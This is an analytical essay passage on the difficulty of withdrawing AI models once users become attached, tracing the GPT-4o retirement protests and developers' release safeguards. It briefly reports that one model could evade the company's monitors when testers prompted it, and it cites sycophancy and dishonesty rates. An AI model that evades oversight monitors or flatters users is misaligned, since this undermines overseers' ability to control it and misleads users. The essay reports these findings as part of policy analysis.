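A model version gets harder to withdraw as people become attached to it. OpenAI found this out when it tried to remove GPT‑4o, which many users loved for the warm manner that had worried critics.

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT‑5 and removed GPT‑4o from ChatGPT. Users protested at once, and within days Altman admitted that OpenAI had "for sure underestimated" how much some of GPT‑4o's qualities mattered to people, as Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* reports. On 12 August he announced its return for paying users, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025). He also promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to VentureBeat. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, also linked the anger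 to the router, which chose the model for users.

The campaign to keep GPT‑4o carried on for more than a year. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese report on the campaign, gives many of the dates. In late September 2025, users noticed that ChatGPT was switching some emotional conversations to another model even when they had selected GPT‑4o. Turley said this was a safety measure.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT‑4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and the company said that feedback from GPT‑4o's fans had helped shape the personalities of GPT‑5.1 and GPT‑5.2. Campaigners from the #keep4o movement replied that ChatGPT kept switching people to newer models and that free users could not select GPT‑4o at all. In their *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), they called the decision a "calculated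 breach of trust" and complained that 15 days was not enough notice. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes users' attempts to build their own replacements.

OpenAI went ahead. Small (2026) reports in *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* that more than 21,000 people had signed a petition to save GPT‑4o, and that one woman was in tears over the "death" of her AI husband. Small also notes that several wrongful-death lawsuits mention the model. On 28 February, more than 30 people held a vigil with hundreds of paper cranes outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco.

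At the end of July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. The coalition wanted the version from March 2025, the month OpenAI released GG. By 11 October, its petition had 23,930 signatures, and 量子位 reported that OpenAI still had not responded.

Software developers could still use GPT‑4o through OpenAI's API, but the company plans to end that access on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). OpenAI removed the newer GPT‑5.1, which GPT‑4o's fans had helped to shape, from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026 (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). In November users were upset again, this time about losing GPT‑5.6 (Blake, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, 2026).

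These protests are easy to overstate, because fewer than 24,000 signatures is a small number for a product with hundreds of millions of users. Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University studied nearly 1,500 posts on X from the week GPT‑4o first disappeared and found that over 33% called the chatbot more than a tool and 22% described it as a companion, according to Free Press Journal. But people who posted about the loss were probably more attached to GPT‑4o than most of its users.

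Even so, OpenAI needed six months and two attempts to remove the model from ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that experts considered GPT‑5 safer than GPT‑4o, so for those months some people were choosing the riskier model. HH, by contrast, disappeared within a week. Rollback is easiest in the first few days, before people depend on a version, but dependence and other slow harms may take weeks to appear. If users enjoy a fault, L should therefore include the distress that removing the model later would cause.

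The protests also give reviewers a reason to be cautious about vetoes. Some autistic users said GPT‑4o helped them sort out their feelings and express themselves, and a panel that vetoed its warmth would have deprived them of that help. Delaying the release to test whether the model could stay warm without flattering users might have served them better than a veto or a later withdrawal.

Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. According to 量子位, it also kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying users after retiring it in January 2026. These measures make withdrawing a model less final, though keeping an old model available would not be a good answer if it were seriously harmful.

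### What developers now do

After HH, OpenAI made a firm commitment to block launches over bad behaviour, but it planned an opt-in "alpha" phase only "in some cases". It did develop a sycophancy test, since it published sycophancy rates for GPT‑5 in August 2025.

The commitment to block launches is harder to check. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes new alignment evaluations that a model had to pass before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. OpenAI also paused internal work with Astra models that did not comply with its new safeguards. So the company now stops some uses of a model because of how the model might behave. But it introduced these measures because Astra is a powerful autonomous agent with dangerous hacking abilities, which is quite a different concern from a tester's feeling that a chatbot is too flattering.

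The system card also includes a test for emotional reliance, which OpenAI's release process lacked at the time of HH. Astra handled emotional reliance among users under 18 better than GPT‑5.6 Sol did.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI still released the model, and responded to these findings by adding more monitoring. Extra safeguards can be a reasonable alternative to a hold if they reduce L enough.

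OpenAI delayed the general release of GPT‑5.6 at the request of the US government. TechRadar's *OpenAI's next ChatGPT-5.6 upgrade may be too powerful to launch* reports that the company first gave a small group of trusted partners a limited preview. The preview may produce useful feedback, but it differs from the opt-in phase for interested users that OpenAI described in 2025.

A closer example is ChatGPT's "adult mode", a feature that would have allowed erotic conversations and that experts helped to stop. Altman announced it in October 2025. In January 2026 OpenAI's council of eight outside advisers on wellbeing unanimously opposed it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. The advisers feared that users would become emotionally dependent and that children would get around the age checks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing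 advisors warned against erotic mode* reports that the system for estimating users' ages had at times mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. OpenAI had already told the council that it planned to go ahead despite the advisers' concerns.

OpenAI postponed the feature indefinitely in March, for reasons that went beyond the advisers' warning. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that engineers struggled to keep illegal scenarios out of the model's replies, that some staff objected, and that investors saw little profit for the risk. The investors' objection may have been decisive, since the advisers had no power to hold the release and their unanimous warning had not changed OpenAI's plans in January.

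In none of these cases did OpenAI block a model update because its own reviewers disliked how it behaved. That doesn't show that the company has broken its promise, because a blocked update leaves little public trace. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing how many holds its reviewers have called and how each ended.

xAI continues to publish a sycophancy test. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) gives a sycophancy rate of 0.04%, compared with 0.01% for Grok 4.5, and a dishonesty rate of 1.90%, compared with 0.67%. The sycophancy figures could easily differ by chance. If the test had 10,000 questions, they would represent four failures and one. The rise in dishonesty is less likely to be chance if the test was about as large as the original MASK, with its 1,000 questions.

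The sycophancy test uses only questions with a correct answer, so a model could score very well on it and still praise a hopeless business plan. The card's section on behaviour consists of these two tests, with no expert review of the model's manner. When xAI published the card in August, Grok 4.6 was available mainly for coding and office work. The company planned to add it later to its consumer apps, where flattery would probably matter more.

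Google DeepMind's human red teamers have some independence because they work outside the development team. Anthropic did not count its staff's impressions of Claude Mythos Preview as evidence for or against the formal evaluations. On paper, its informal testers therefore have less influence over a release than OpenAI promised to give its own in 2025.
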